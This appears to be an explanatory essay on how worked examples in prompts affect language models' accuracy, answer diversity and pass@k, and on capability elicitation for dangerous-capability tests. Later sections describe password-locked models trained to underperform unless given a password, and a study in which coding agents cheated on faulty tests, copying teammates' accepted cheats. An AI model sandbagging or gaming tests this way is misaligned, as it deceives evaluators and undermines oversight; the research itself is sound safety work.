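An example can do little to narrow a model's answers to a mathematics problem, but it can still make them wrong. Reasoning models reason at length in writing before they answer, so an example in the prompt can affect both the reasoning and the answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models complete worked solutions to problems very similar to the one they had to solve. The worked solutions made all five models less accurate.

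Three of the five were small Qwen3 models. The other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the worked solutions, so their style matched those two models' training data. For each test question, a search program picked the most similar problems from a collection of about 114,000 and put their solutions at the start of the prompt.

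On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

Some of this loss may be due to the length of the prompt. The AIME examples averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning, so three took up over 18,000. Wang and colleagues set a maximum context length of 32,000 tokens. If this covered both the prompt and the reply, three examples left fewer than 14,000 tokens for the model's own reasoning, which may be too few for a hard problem. Testing an equally long prompt about something else would have shown how much length matters, but the researchers report no such comparison.

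### Copied steps and missed methods

Wang and colleagues write the probability of a reply as a product:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

Here x is the question, D the examples, z the model's reasoning and y its final answer. The examples appear in both factors, so they can mislead the model while it reasons and again when it answers.

The researchers describe two ways this happens. In the first, the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from its solution. In their main case, the example is about making the difference between two four-digit numbers as small as possible using the digits 1 to 8, and its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem uses the same digits but is about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions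 must each add up to 18.

Wang and colleagues regard this as inappropriate copying, but the copied claim is true. A multiple of 22 must end in an even digit, and the sums of its digits in odd and even positions must differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves only 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require one sum to be 29, but the four largest digits add up to only 26. The difference is therefore 0, and each sum is 18.

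The model's actual mistake was to leave out the requirement that the last digit be even. Of the 4,608 arrangements divisible by 11, exactly half are even, so this omission would double the count. The example's solution had no condition on the last digit, and following its outline may have led the model to omit one, though the model could also have done so without an example.

In the second kind of failure, the example contains a useful method and the model doesn't apply it. One example turns a seating rule into a list of forbidden neighbours, such as A and B or B and C. In the new problem, eight people choose from sixteen chairs in a row, and nobody may sit next to two others. The same method would give a list of forbidden groups of three. The model instead treated the rule as a ban on any two people sitting side by side, which leaves 9 choices of chairs instead of 2,907.

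This case could equally be copying, because the example's rule was about pairs and the model applied a rule about pairs to the new problem. In a physics case, the model more clearly failed to use the method. The example calculated how far an unstable particle travels by finding its lifetime at rest, its longer lifetime at high speed, and then the distance. The new question needed the same three steps, but the model skipped the second.

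Wang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often each failure occurs, so the loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. They also report only average accuracy, which doesn't show whether repeated attempts became more alike or how pass@k changed.

### Removing the example before the model solves the problem

As a first remedy, the researchers let the model write its reasoning with the example in view, then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and its reasoning. This worked better than an ordinary prompt with one example but not as well as a prompt with none, possibly because the example had still misled the reasoning.

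Their main remedy, Insight-to-Solve, has three steps:

1. The model sees the example question and the new question, without the solution, and writes down how they are similar and how they differ.
2. It then sees the example's solution as well, and picks out the techniques that should help with the new problem.
3. The researchers remove the solution, and the model solves the new problem using the comparison and the techniques.

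In the divisibility case, the model might first note that both problems use the digits 1 to 8 but only the new one involves divisibility. In the second step, it might keep the idea of splitting the digits into groups. By the third step, it no longer has the old solution to copy, although the prompt printed in the paper still includes the example question.

A longer version adds as many as three rounds of revision, in which the model suggests a correction to its reasoning, checks it and rewrites the reasoning. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025. For the votes, the model solved each problem 3 or 32 times without examples, and its most common answer counted as its final answer.

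| Model | No examples | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | Insight-to-Solve with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |

Insight-to-Solve scored higher than prompting without examples for all three models, and revision improved the scores further. On GPQA Diamond, the basic method added 0.1 to 2.0 points, and the version with revision added 3.4 to 3.9. On AIME, GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 34% to 48%. It is not a reasoning model, so it may have benefited mainly from having more steps to work in. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points.

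On a set of general questions, the version with revision raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 57.7% to 68.4% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 51.3% to 49.3%.

These results show that the method removes the harm, but they are weaker evidence that the example helps. Insight-to-Solve calls the model several times, and voting with a similar amount of computation gave similar scores. With 30 problems and five runs, its lead over a vote of 3 is two to four more correct answers in 150 attempts. The 14-billion-weight model also scored 56.7%, higher than with basic Insight-to-Solve, by criticising and revising its own drafts without any example. Running the three steps with an unrelated example would show how much the similar one contributes.

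Insight-to-Solve resembles how some people in Chan and colleagues' treasure hunt used the examples to understand the problem instead of starting from them. An ordinary prompt lets a model start from the old solution, while Insight-to-Solve makes it first work out what the two problems have in common. The comparison is loose because the people compared several scored squares on the same grid, whereas the model compares two different problems and has only one solution. The people also kept their examples throughout, so the treasure hunt had no equivalent of removing the solution.

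### Why would a model copy from an example?

One possible explanation is that models contain induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described them in 2022. An induction head is a type of attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the calculation for the next one. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to produce B next.

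Suppose a prompt includes the example "a tap that shuts itself off", and the model's reply so far is "a valve that". First, an earlier attention head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "shuts" carries a record of "that". The induction head then finds tokens that carry a record of the current word, "that", and raises the score of "shuts" as the next word. If the prompt also includes "a shower head that limits the flow", the induction head can raise the score of "limits" too.

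Some induction heads respond to similar as well as identical text, so they could continue a pattern such as a translation or a style of answer. This would fit the divisibility case, where both problems mention the digits 1 to 8 and the model repeated what had followed that phrase. But Wang and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, and Olsson and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from much smaller models.

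The Bayesian account, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats examples as evidence about what the task is. A model that has learned from many kinds of text starts with some probability for each possible task, and every example makes some tasks more likely:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) · P(examples | task)

Take the water office's request again, and suppose that there are only two possibilities. Either the office wants gadgets, in which case every example will be a gadget, or it wants ideas of any kind. In the second case, 30% of ideas are gadgets, 20% habits, 20% repairs, 20% ways to reuse water and 10% tariffs. Before seeing any examples, the model gives the gadgets-only task a probability of 10%. After two gadgets, the probability is

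0.1 · 1 · 1 / (0.1 · 1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.3 · 0.3) = 0.1 / 0.181 ≈ 0.55

The table shows how this changes the answers. The last column is the effective number of solution types across many independent answers.

| Gadgets shown as examples | Probability that the office wants only gadgets | Share of answers that are gadgets | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 37% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 27% | 49% | 4.0 |
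| 2 | 55% | 69% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 1.8 |

Similar examples therefore concentrate the answers even if the model copies no words from them. A single dissimilar example can undo this. If the second example were a shorter shower, it would rule out the gadgets-only task and raise the effective number to 4.7. Perttula and Liikkanen expected a similar effect in human designers.

On this account, narrowing is sensible if the examples are typical of what the office wants, but not if the office chose them for another reason, perhaps because they were the first two ideas anyone had. If the prompt mentioned that reason, an ideal solver would take it into account, but an induction head might still make the words in the examples more likely.

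The two accounts are compatible, because induction heads are a mechanism and the Bayesian account describes what the model's calculations achieve overall. Either could explain why models given eight demonstrations with the same nonsense label almost always repeated that label.

### Do models weigh instructions against examples?

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, extended the Bayesian account to prompts that both describe and demonstrate a task. They measured a description's value by the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount.

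To see how close language models come to ideal use of a description, they used a task with an exact answer. The demonstrations were numbers scattered around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and the model had to predict the next number. Some prompts added a description, such as a sentence saying that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. The best prediction is then

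(c · m + n · ȳ) / (c + n)

where m is the mean given in the description, n is the number of demonstrations and ȳ is their average. The weight c is (60/30)², or 4, so this description counts as much as four demonstrations. If two demonstrations average 570, the best prediction is (4 · 510 + 2 · 570) / 6 = 530. With a standard deviation of 10 in the description, c rises to 36 and the best prediction is about 513.

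Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on 200 such tasks. When the description counted as much as 36 demonstrations, the five models they ran with reasoning off each got less than a third of the possible benefit. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two of the open models predicted almost as well as the formula.

A description can also be wrong, and a model can't detect this from the description alone. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how much this risk reduces a description's value in a regression task with five unknown numbers. A very specific description was as useful as about 106 demonstrations if it was certain to be right, but only 4.7 if there was a 10% chance that it was about a different task. Demonstrations make it possible to check the description, so after 100 of them, the doubtful description was as useful as another 83.5 demonstrations.

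In the number-prediction task, the researchers then told the models there was a 10% chance the description was wrong. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again did as well as an ideal predictor, relying less on descriptions that the demonstrations contradicted. With reasoning off, they got only about a fifth of the possible benefit.

GPT-6 Sol is a recent model, so these results are more relevant to current systems than those of Wang and colleagues. They suggest that a reasoning model might give proper weight to a note saying that the examples in a prompt are only illustrations. But averaging numbers is much simpler than deciding how far to follow a worked solution, and the prompts stated exactly how reliable everything was, which a note to a chatbot rarely does.

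### When examples hardly matter

Wang and colleagues' models seem to have been influenced too much by their examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded almost the opposite about other models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. These were ordinary chat models asked to reason step by step on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

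A scoring error made examples appear to help on GSM8K. The instructions told the model to put its answer in a box, but the scoring software took the last number in each reply as the answer. If another number came after the box, the software marked a correct reply wrong. Models avoided this problem when they imitated the examples, which ended with "So the answer is" and a number. When Cheng and colleagues made the software read the box, prompts without examples scored higher than any of the earlier results with examples.

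The examples helped with scoring even when they contained almost no mathematics. When the researchers replaced the questions and worked steps with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase, scores remained above the uncorrected result without examples. When they also replaced the closing phrase, the benefit disappeared.

They then used the corrected scoring to compare seven ways of choosing eight examples. Most results were no better than those without examples. Worked solutions from stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, did better than the usual short ones and occasionally beat the prompt without examples. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests the models were using little of the examples' content.

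Examples did make weaker and older models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B) clearly more accurate, perhaps because these models couldn't produce the intermediate steps on their own. All the models in the study are now old, but the pattern suggests that worked examples help less as models improve.

It is unclear why DeepSeek-R1's solutions did little harm here but so much in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues tested models trained for long reasoning, and their AIME problems were harder. Either difference could matter. Steady accuracy also doesn't prove that a model ignored its examples, as Cobbina and Zhou's flip counts showed.

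### Examples that show only the answer

Examples that show only final answers can lead a model to skip its own reasoning. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 12 Southeast Asian languages, compared prompts with no examples to prompts with three examples that gave answers without reasoning. With the examples, scores were notably worse on mathematics and science questions, but most models improved at summarising and at answering questions about a passage.

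Han and colleagues suggest that the examples led models to answer the mathematics and science questions directly, whereas models without examples were free to reason first. For the other two tasks, the examples showed the expected form of the answer, and a model could copy it without losing anything it needed. If this is right, the mathematics result is fixation on a format, because the model copies the short answer format and omits the reasoning that would have led to a correct answer. Adding written steps to the same three examples would test this hypothesis.

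Reasoning models can also lose accuracy on very easy problems. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave models a written commentary on a football shootout and asked who had won. Some versions changed the rules, for example by giving a point for each miss. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Nemotron Ultra 253B, two reasoning models from 2025, answered every question correctly under all seven sets of rules.

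With three correctly answered questions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 98% under the normal rules and 88% when misses scored. Nemotron stayed at 100% under the normal rules but fell to 94% when misses scored. The questions in the test with examples came from the harder half of the original set, so the comparison is unfair to models that had struggled with those questions. This matters less for DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron, which had made no mistakes. Albright and colleagues don't know why accuracy fell, but suggest that the models may not have been used to the "Q:" and "A:" format. The examples used the same rules as the final question, so a change of rules can't have misled the models.

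### Examples with a method but no answer to copy

Examples can also help a model use information it already has. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested this with fruits placed on hidden grids, the simplest of which was four squares by four. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruits in the order someone would pass them on a random walk between neighboring squares. It then gives six pairs of fruits that are two squares apart in the same direction, and asks which fruit is two squares from another one in that direction. To answer properly, a model has to work out the layout of the grid from the walk.

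Each demonstration was a complete solved round with the fruits in different places, so knowing that a lime was two squares from a fig in the demonstration did not help locate limes or figs in the new round. The demonstrations still raised accuracy in nine models from seven families, including when the demonstration grids had a different shape.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple program to tell from the internal activity of three Qwen3 models which fruits were neighbours. It worked about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the models had formed a map of the new grid before they saw any solved rounds. The researchers then erased the map information and compared the damage with that from erasing unrelated information. In 12 of 15 comparisons, the extra damage from losing the map was clearly greater with 16 demonstrations than with none. This suggests that the demonstrations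 led the models to use the map more.

A large part of the improvement came from something simpler, ruling out fruits that had already appeared. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the question include 13 of the 16 fruits. A model that learns from the demonstrations that the answer is always a new fruit has only three left to choose from. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk, which destroyed most of the information about the map, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before.

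Shuffling clearly affected the three commercial models (GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus), so elimination can't explain all of their improvement. GPT-6.1-Terra's accuracy exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues' examples resembled the new problem closely enough that a step from an example could look right. In the fruit task, the method carries over from one round to the next but the old answers don't. Examples may therefore be safer when they share a method with the problem but few of its details, though no one has tested this directly by varying the details within one experiment. The fruit task also differed from Wang and colleagues' study in requiring an immediate answer, with reasoning turned off in GPT-6.1-Terra and set to low in Gemini-3.8-Flash. Its results show that examples can still help recent models, but not whether a closely matched worked solution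 would mislead them when they reason at length.

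## How narrower attempts change a capability estimate

Before releasing a model, a developer may want evidence that it can't help someone build a weapon or break into a power station's computers. A low test score is weak evidence if a different prompt would have raised it. Testers therefore try to make the model perform as well as it can, which is called capability elicitation. They have to decide whether to put example solutions in the prompt, because an example can raise the average score but reduce the number of tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts.

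### What testers want to know

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist its researchers use, which is meant mainly to avoid underestimating models. The techniques include prompts that encourage a model to plan or split up a task, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques helped as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

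Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing as a motivated bad actor would put in. A low score can then support an "inability" safety case, an argument that the model can't cause severe harm because it lacks the necessary skills. That argument fails if the testers missed a prompt that an attacker would have found.

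Testers have no natural stopping point, because some further improvement is always possible. Shah and colleagues consider having testers put in more effort than any attacker would, but think this is probably too cautious. They leave open how much effort is enough.

In its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, the independent evaluator METR counts elicitation as adequate if another team couldn't quickly and predictably raise the score. METR's guidelines also have testers correct failures that would be easy to fix, such as a fault in the software around the model. METR acknowledges in its *Resources* that testers may miss a limitation that is easy to fix, or excuse a failure that reflects a real lack of ability.

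None of these accounts of elicitation mentions example solutions in prompts. The newest official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not mention them in its advice on elicitation either. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and recommends experimenting with instructions, formatting and reasoning effort, and recording what each change does. Examples are clearly another prompting technique a tester might try, but the guidance does not warn that an example can improve results on one measure and worsen them on another.

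The measures differ because "the most a model can do" is ambiguous. METR's protocol has testers look for the best prompts and tools on practice tasks, then average the results of repeated runs on the real ones. The result therefore reflects the best prompts and tools they found, but the model's average performance across attempts. An average suits a threat in which the attacker gets one chance, such as a phone call to trick a bank employee. The best of many attempts matters more if the attacker loses little by failing and can easily recognise success, as when someone tries programs until one gets past a lock. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good testing practice, recommends allowing many attempts where the threat makes them relevant, and gives coding as an example.

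### Counting repeated attempts

The usual measure for many attempts is pass@k. If every attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give a formula for this. The tester makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, counts the c successes and calculates

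pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 5, 56 of the 252 groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tester then averages the estimates over all the tasks.

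Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate, c/n, straight into the first formula gives a biased estimate. In the same example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. The bias can be large. If p is 0.2 and the tester makes ten attempts, the true pass@10 is 0.89, but the shortcut gives 0.76 on average. The first formula flattens out as p rises, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it.

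Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 problems with automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. Their paper shows three of the problems, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The hardest is to write a program that undoes a rotation of letters in groups of three. By the first formula, the average for these three problems is 0.36 for one attempt, 0.63 for ten and 0.80 for 100. Most of the improvement between ten and 100 attempts comes from the hardest problem, where the chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.39. A high pass@k therefore depends on keeping rare successes possible.

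The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For a small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of answers at higher temperatures, which helps because pass@k needs only one correct answer.

A high pass@k is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training. It solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when automatic checks picked the best attempt, and 44.5% when the chosen attempt was instead the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

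The measure is also unreliable when guessing is easy. Random guessing on questions with four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. The measure works best for tasks such as programming, where a wrong answer rarely passes by luck.

### An example that raises the average and lowers the ceiling

In a hypothetical programming test, half the tasks can be solved only with method A and the other half only with method B. Without an example in the prompt, the model picks each method half the time, and it succeeds 40% of the time when the method fits the task. Each attempt at any task therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89.

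The tester now adds a solved task that uses method A. The model picks A 95% of the time, and the example also makes it more careful, so it succeeds 60% of the time when the method fits. The success probability for each attempt becomes

A tasks: 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57

B tasks: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

The average rises to 0.30. Ten attempts now solve nearly all the A tasks but only 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, of the B tasks, so pass@10 falls to 0.63.

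Suppose instead that the prompt contains one example of each method, and the model again picks each half the time but keeps the higher success rate of 60%. Every attempt then succeeds with probability 0.30, and both measures are higher than without examples.

| | No example | Example of A | One example of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correct in at least five of nine attempts | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
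| pass@10 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| pass@100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The second row shows why testers have to choose a measure before they choose a prompt. If a task counts as solved only when most attempts are right, the example of A is by far the best prompt in the table, because it makes the model reliable on half the tasks. It is the worst if a single success is enough. The international network notes that pass@k, majority votes and averages measure different things, and asks testers to state which one they used.

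With up to three attempts, the model solves more tasks when it sees the example of A than when it sees no example, but from the fourth attempt on it solves fewer. With the example, it needs about 50 attempts to solve as many tasks as it solves in ten without one. By 100 attempts the difference has almost disappeared, because the model still tries B occasionally. If the example stopped the model from ever trying B, it would never solve more than half the tasks, however many attempts it had.

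An example can also lower pass@k without changing the average success rate. If the success rate with a fitting method had stayed at 40%, the probabilities would have been 0.38 on the A tasks and 0.02 on the B tasks. The average would still be 0.20, but pass@10 would be 0.59 instead of 0.89. For a given average, pass@k is highest when the chance of success is the same on every task, so it falls if an example raises that chance on some tasks and lowers it equally on others. In Cobbina and Zhou's experiments, many answers changed while accuracy stayed level, which shows that examples can have such mixed effects on real questions. The experiments used only one answer per question, so they couldn't measure pass@k.

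METR's protocol shows how this could affect a headline figure. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take people, adds up the levels' average success rates to get L, and converts L into a time horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. If one level consisted of the tasks in the invented case, the example of A would add 0.10 to L and lengthen the horizon by about 15%. If the protocol used pass@10 instead of the average success rate, the same example would subtract 0.26 from L and shorten the horizon by about 30%.

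Repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem. METR recommends that a developer who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold. But if every run uses the same prompt, the interval reflects only random variation between runs. More runs with the example of A would make the estimate of 0.63 more precise without showing that the model could reach 0.89.

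Raising the temperature would help somewhat. If the choice of method depended on a single token, a change from 1 to 2 would increase B's share of the attempts from 5% to 19% and bring pass@10 back up to 0.85, provided the rest of each answer didn't suffer. It probably would suffer, as GPT-4o's product ideas did at that temperature, because temperature affects every token in the program, not only the choice of method.

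Dividing the attempts between prompts would be better. If five attempts use an example of A and five use an equally helpful example of B, the model solves 99% of the tasks in ten attempts, and the average stays at 0.30. This is slightly better than putting both examples in one prompt, because about half the attempts at every task are sure to use the right method. With both examples in one prompt, the model might by chance choose the wrong method in eight or nine of the ten attempts.

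These figures depend on which methods solve which tasks. If method A solved every task, the example would raise both pass@1 and pass@10. So would an example that showed only the required output format and didn't affect the choice of method. An example lowers pass@k most when the tasks need different methods and the model would have tried several of them on its own.

### Models that do worse without examples

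*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex, compares the company's new base model with several others. Base models haven't yet been trained as assistants. Most of the tests include examples in the prompt, usually five, or one for programming. For the hardest mathematics and programming problems, Yandex used no examples, because they can constrain how long a model reasons. It gave the models up to 32 attempts at these problems, since base models often make formatting mistakes and their results vary a lot between attempts.

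A model that sees a short worked solution may well write a short one, even when the problem needs more work. On MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, the researchers found that scores generally rose when the demonstrations contained longer reasoning, though the size of the effect differed between models. This fits the explanation, but longer demonstrations may also have been more informative. The researchers also don't compare results with and without demonstrations for the hardest mathematics problems.

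One programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, does appear both with and without a demonstration. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | One demonstration, pass@1 | No demonstration, pass@1 | No demonstration, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 | 59.8 |

The three models are practically tied with one demonstration, but Yandex's model is almost 26 points ahead of Nemotron without it. The demonstration may not be the only cause of this difference, because when the researchers left it out, they also used a temperature of 1 instead of 0 and added a penalty for reusing tokens. They report pass@8 only without the demonstration, so the results don't show whether it made repeated attempts more alike.

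DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 38.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one demonstration. Without demonstrations, it scored close to zero on the reasoning tests in every setting the researchers tried, and they left it out of that comparison. GLM-4.5-Air also did much worse without demonstrations. Anyone who tested these two models only without demonstrations would have wrongly concluded that they could hardly program.

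Yandex's researchers sensibly describe the test without demonstrations as less informative for those two models. According to the international network, a model's result on a prompt that doesn't suit it is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. The network therefore always recommends scoring all models the same way, but says that whether to give them the same prompt depends on what the test is for. Using a single prompt shows which model handles that prompt best, but not the most that each model can do.

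Yandex's model led Qwen by 8.5 points with one attempt per problem but by only 0.8 points with eight, so a ranking can depend on the number of attempts as well as on the format of the examples. If Qwen had a 51.9% chance of solving each problem, eight attempts would solve 99.7% of them. Its pass@8 score was 82.1%, so there must be a sizeable group of problems that it rarely or never solves. The scores alone can't show whether it lacks the ability to solve them or keeps trying the wrong approach, but repeating the test with different examples would help to tell.

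These were all base models, which depend on examples more than assistants do because they haven't been trained to answer questions in a particular form. Cheng and colleagues found that stronger chat models gained little from worked examples in mathematics. A tester can probably leave out examples more safely with a current assistant, but this is easy to check.

### Whether an example reveals an ability or supplies it

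A model may also do badly on a test because someone trained it to. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to check how well elicitation works. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, such as the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of its ability an elicitation method recovered without it.

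Greenblatt and colleagues focused mainly on fine-tuning and offer only limited evidence on few-shot prompting, from a model that answered multiple-choice exam questions. They trained it to give weak answers when the prompt lacked a password, even though the prompt contained one correctly answered example. The example therefore didn't unlock the model's ability, and they conclude that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough. Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions recovered most of the hidden performance.

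This result shows that training can teach a model to disregard a correct example. We can't tell from it how much capability examples would recover from a model without that training, or on tasks with longer answers, where fine-tuning on a single demonstration was often enough to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their models are a poor test of prompting methods in general, because they made no special effort to protect the models against clever prompts.

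*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) confirms that prompting and further training easily bring out the abilities of password-locked models. This is consistent with the exam-question result, because prompting includes much more than adding a solved example. The paper also notes that when a hidden ability is easy to recover, recovering it is better evidence that it was poorly hidden than that the method is strong. Results from these models therefore don't show that a few examples, or any other simple prompt, will reveal what a more carefully trained model can do.

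Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it, which is also useful for ordinary models. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with a given prompt. It possesses the ability if it does so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt can tell a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

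Example solutions can fall on either side of this line. One that shows only where to put the final answer is like the instruction to act as a translator, while a worked solution that contains the crucial step is closer to the dictionary. In the invented case, the rise in success rate from 40% to 60% doesn't by itself show whether the example helped the model use knowledge it already had or gave away part of the solution.

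This may not matter in a test of dangerous abilities. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whatever a motivated attacker could add to the model counts, including fine-tuning, so an example counts if the attacker could have written or found it. But it matters a great deal if the attacker is an amateur and only an expert could have written the example. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their ability to write effective prompts and judge the results. A test with expert examples might then measure what an expert, rather than an amateur, could do with the model.

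### Which error each prompt risks

Testing without examples may underestimate the capability of a model that needs examples of what an answer should look like, as DeepSeek's base model apparently did. A tester can detect this error fairly easily by reading the failed answers, because many of them will be in the wrong form or won't address the task.

If the prompt contains one example, or several that use the same method, testers may underestimate what the model can do in many attempts. This error is harder to detect because the failed answers can look like competent work with the wrong method, and the average score may have gone up, which testers would normally take as a sign of better elicitation. When a reasoning model gets a closely matched worked solution, the average score may fall too.

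Estimates can also be too high, either because an example gives the model help an attacker wouldn't have or because the tester chose the examples by their scores on the test itself. Suppose a tester tries 20 sets of examples on 50 tasks, with one attempt at each task, and every set has a true success rate of 30%. The best set will score about 42% on average by luck alone. To prevent this, the international network recommends adjusting prompts on one group of tasks and reporting results from another that the testers haven't looked at.

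Keeping the tuning tasks separate from the test tasks isn't enough if the two groups need different methods. In the invented case, suppose nine out of ten tuning tasks can be solved with method A. On those tasks, pass@10 is 0.93 with the example of A and 0.89 without it, so the tester keeps the example. On the final test, where half the tasks need method B, pass@10 is 0.63. This overfitting makes the model look weaker than it is, whereas choosing among prompts on the test itself makes it look stronger.

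Which error is worse depends on the claim. A company that advertises how well its model programs should worry most about a score that is too high. When a safety case argues that a model is incapable of something dangerous, a score that is too low is the more dangerous error. A tester can reduce that risk without making more attempts. Instead of making 30 attempts with one prompt, the tester could make ten without examples and ten with each of two dissimilar examples, and count a task as solved if any of the 30 succeeded. Comparing the three groups would also show whether either example made some tasks harder. This works only if lucky guesses rarely pass the checks, and if an attacker could plausibly make that many attempts and recognise the one that worked.

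## Examples and safety-relevant behaviour

An example solution can help testers find out what a model can do, but when they are testing what a model tends to do, the example may create the behaviour they want to measure. If a tester puts three flattering replies in the prompt to a model and then checks whether it flatters the user, any flattery may only be the model following the examples.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An example that gets a model to try is therefore fair in a capability test, whereas a propensity test has to measure whether the model tries without encouragement.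 The scoring guide for automated testers in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) accordingly lowers a tester's score for hinting that the model should show the behaviour being tested.

### Agents that cheat after a teammate has cheated

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how examples of cheating affect AI agents that write programs. Each problem came with a faulty test that checked for a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report that the task was impossible, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test checked for.

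Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and predictions in writing. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, and the record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

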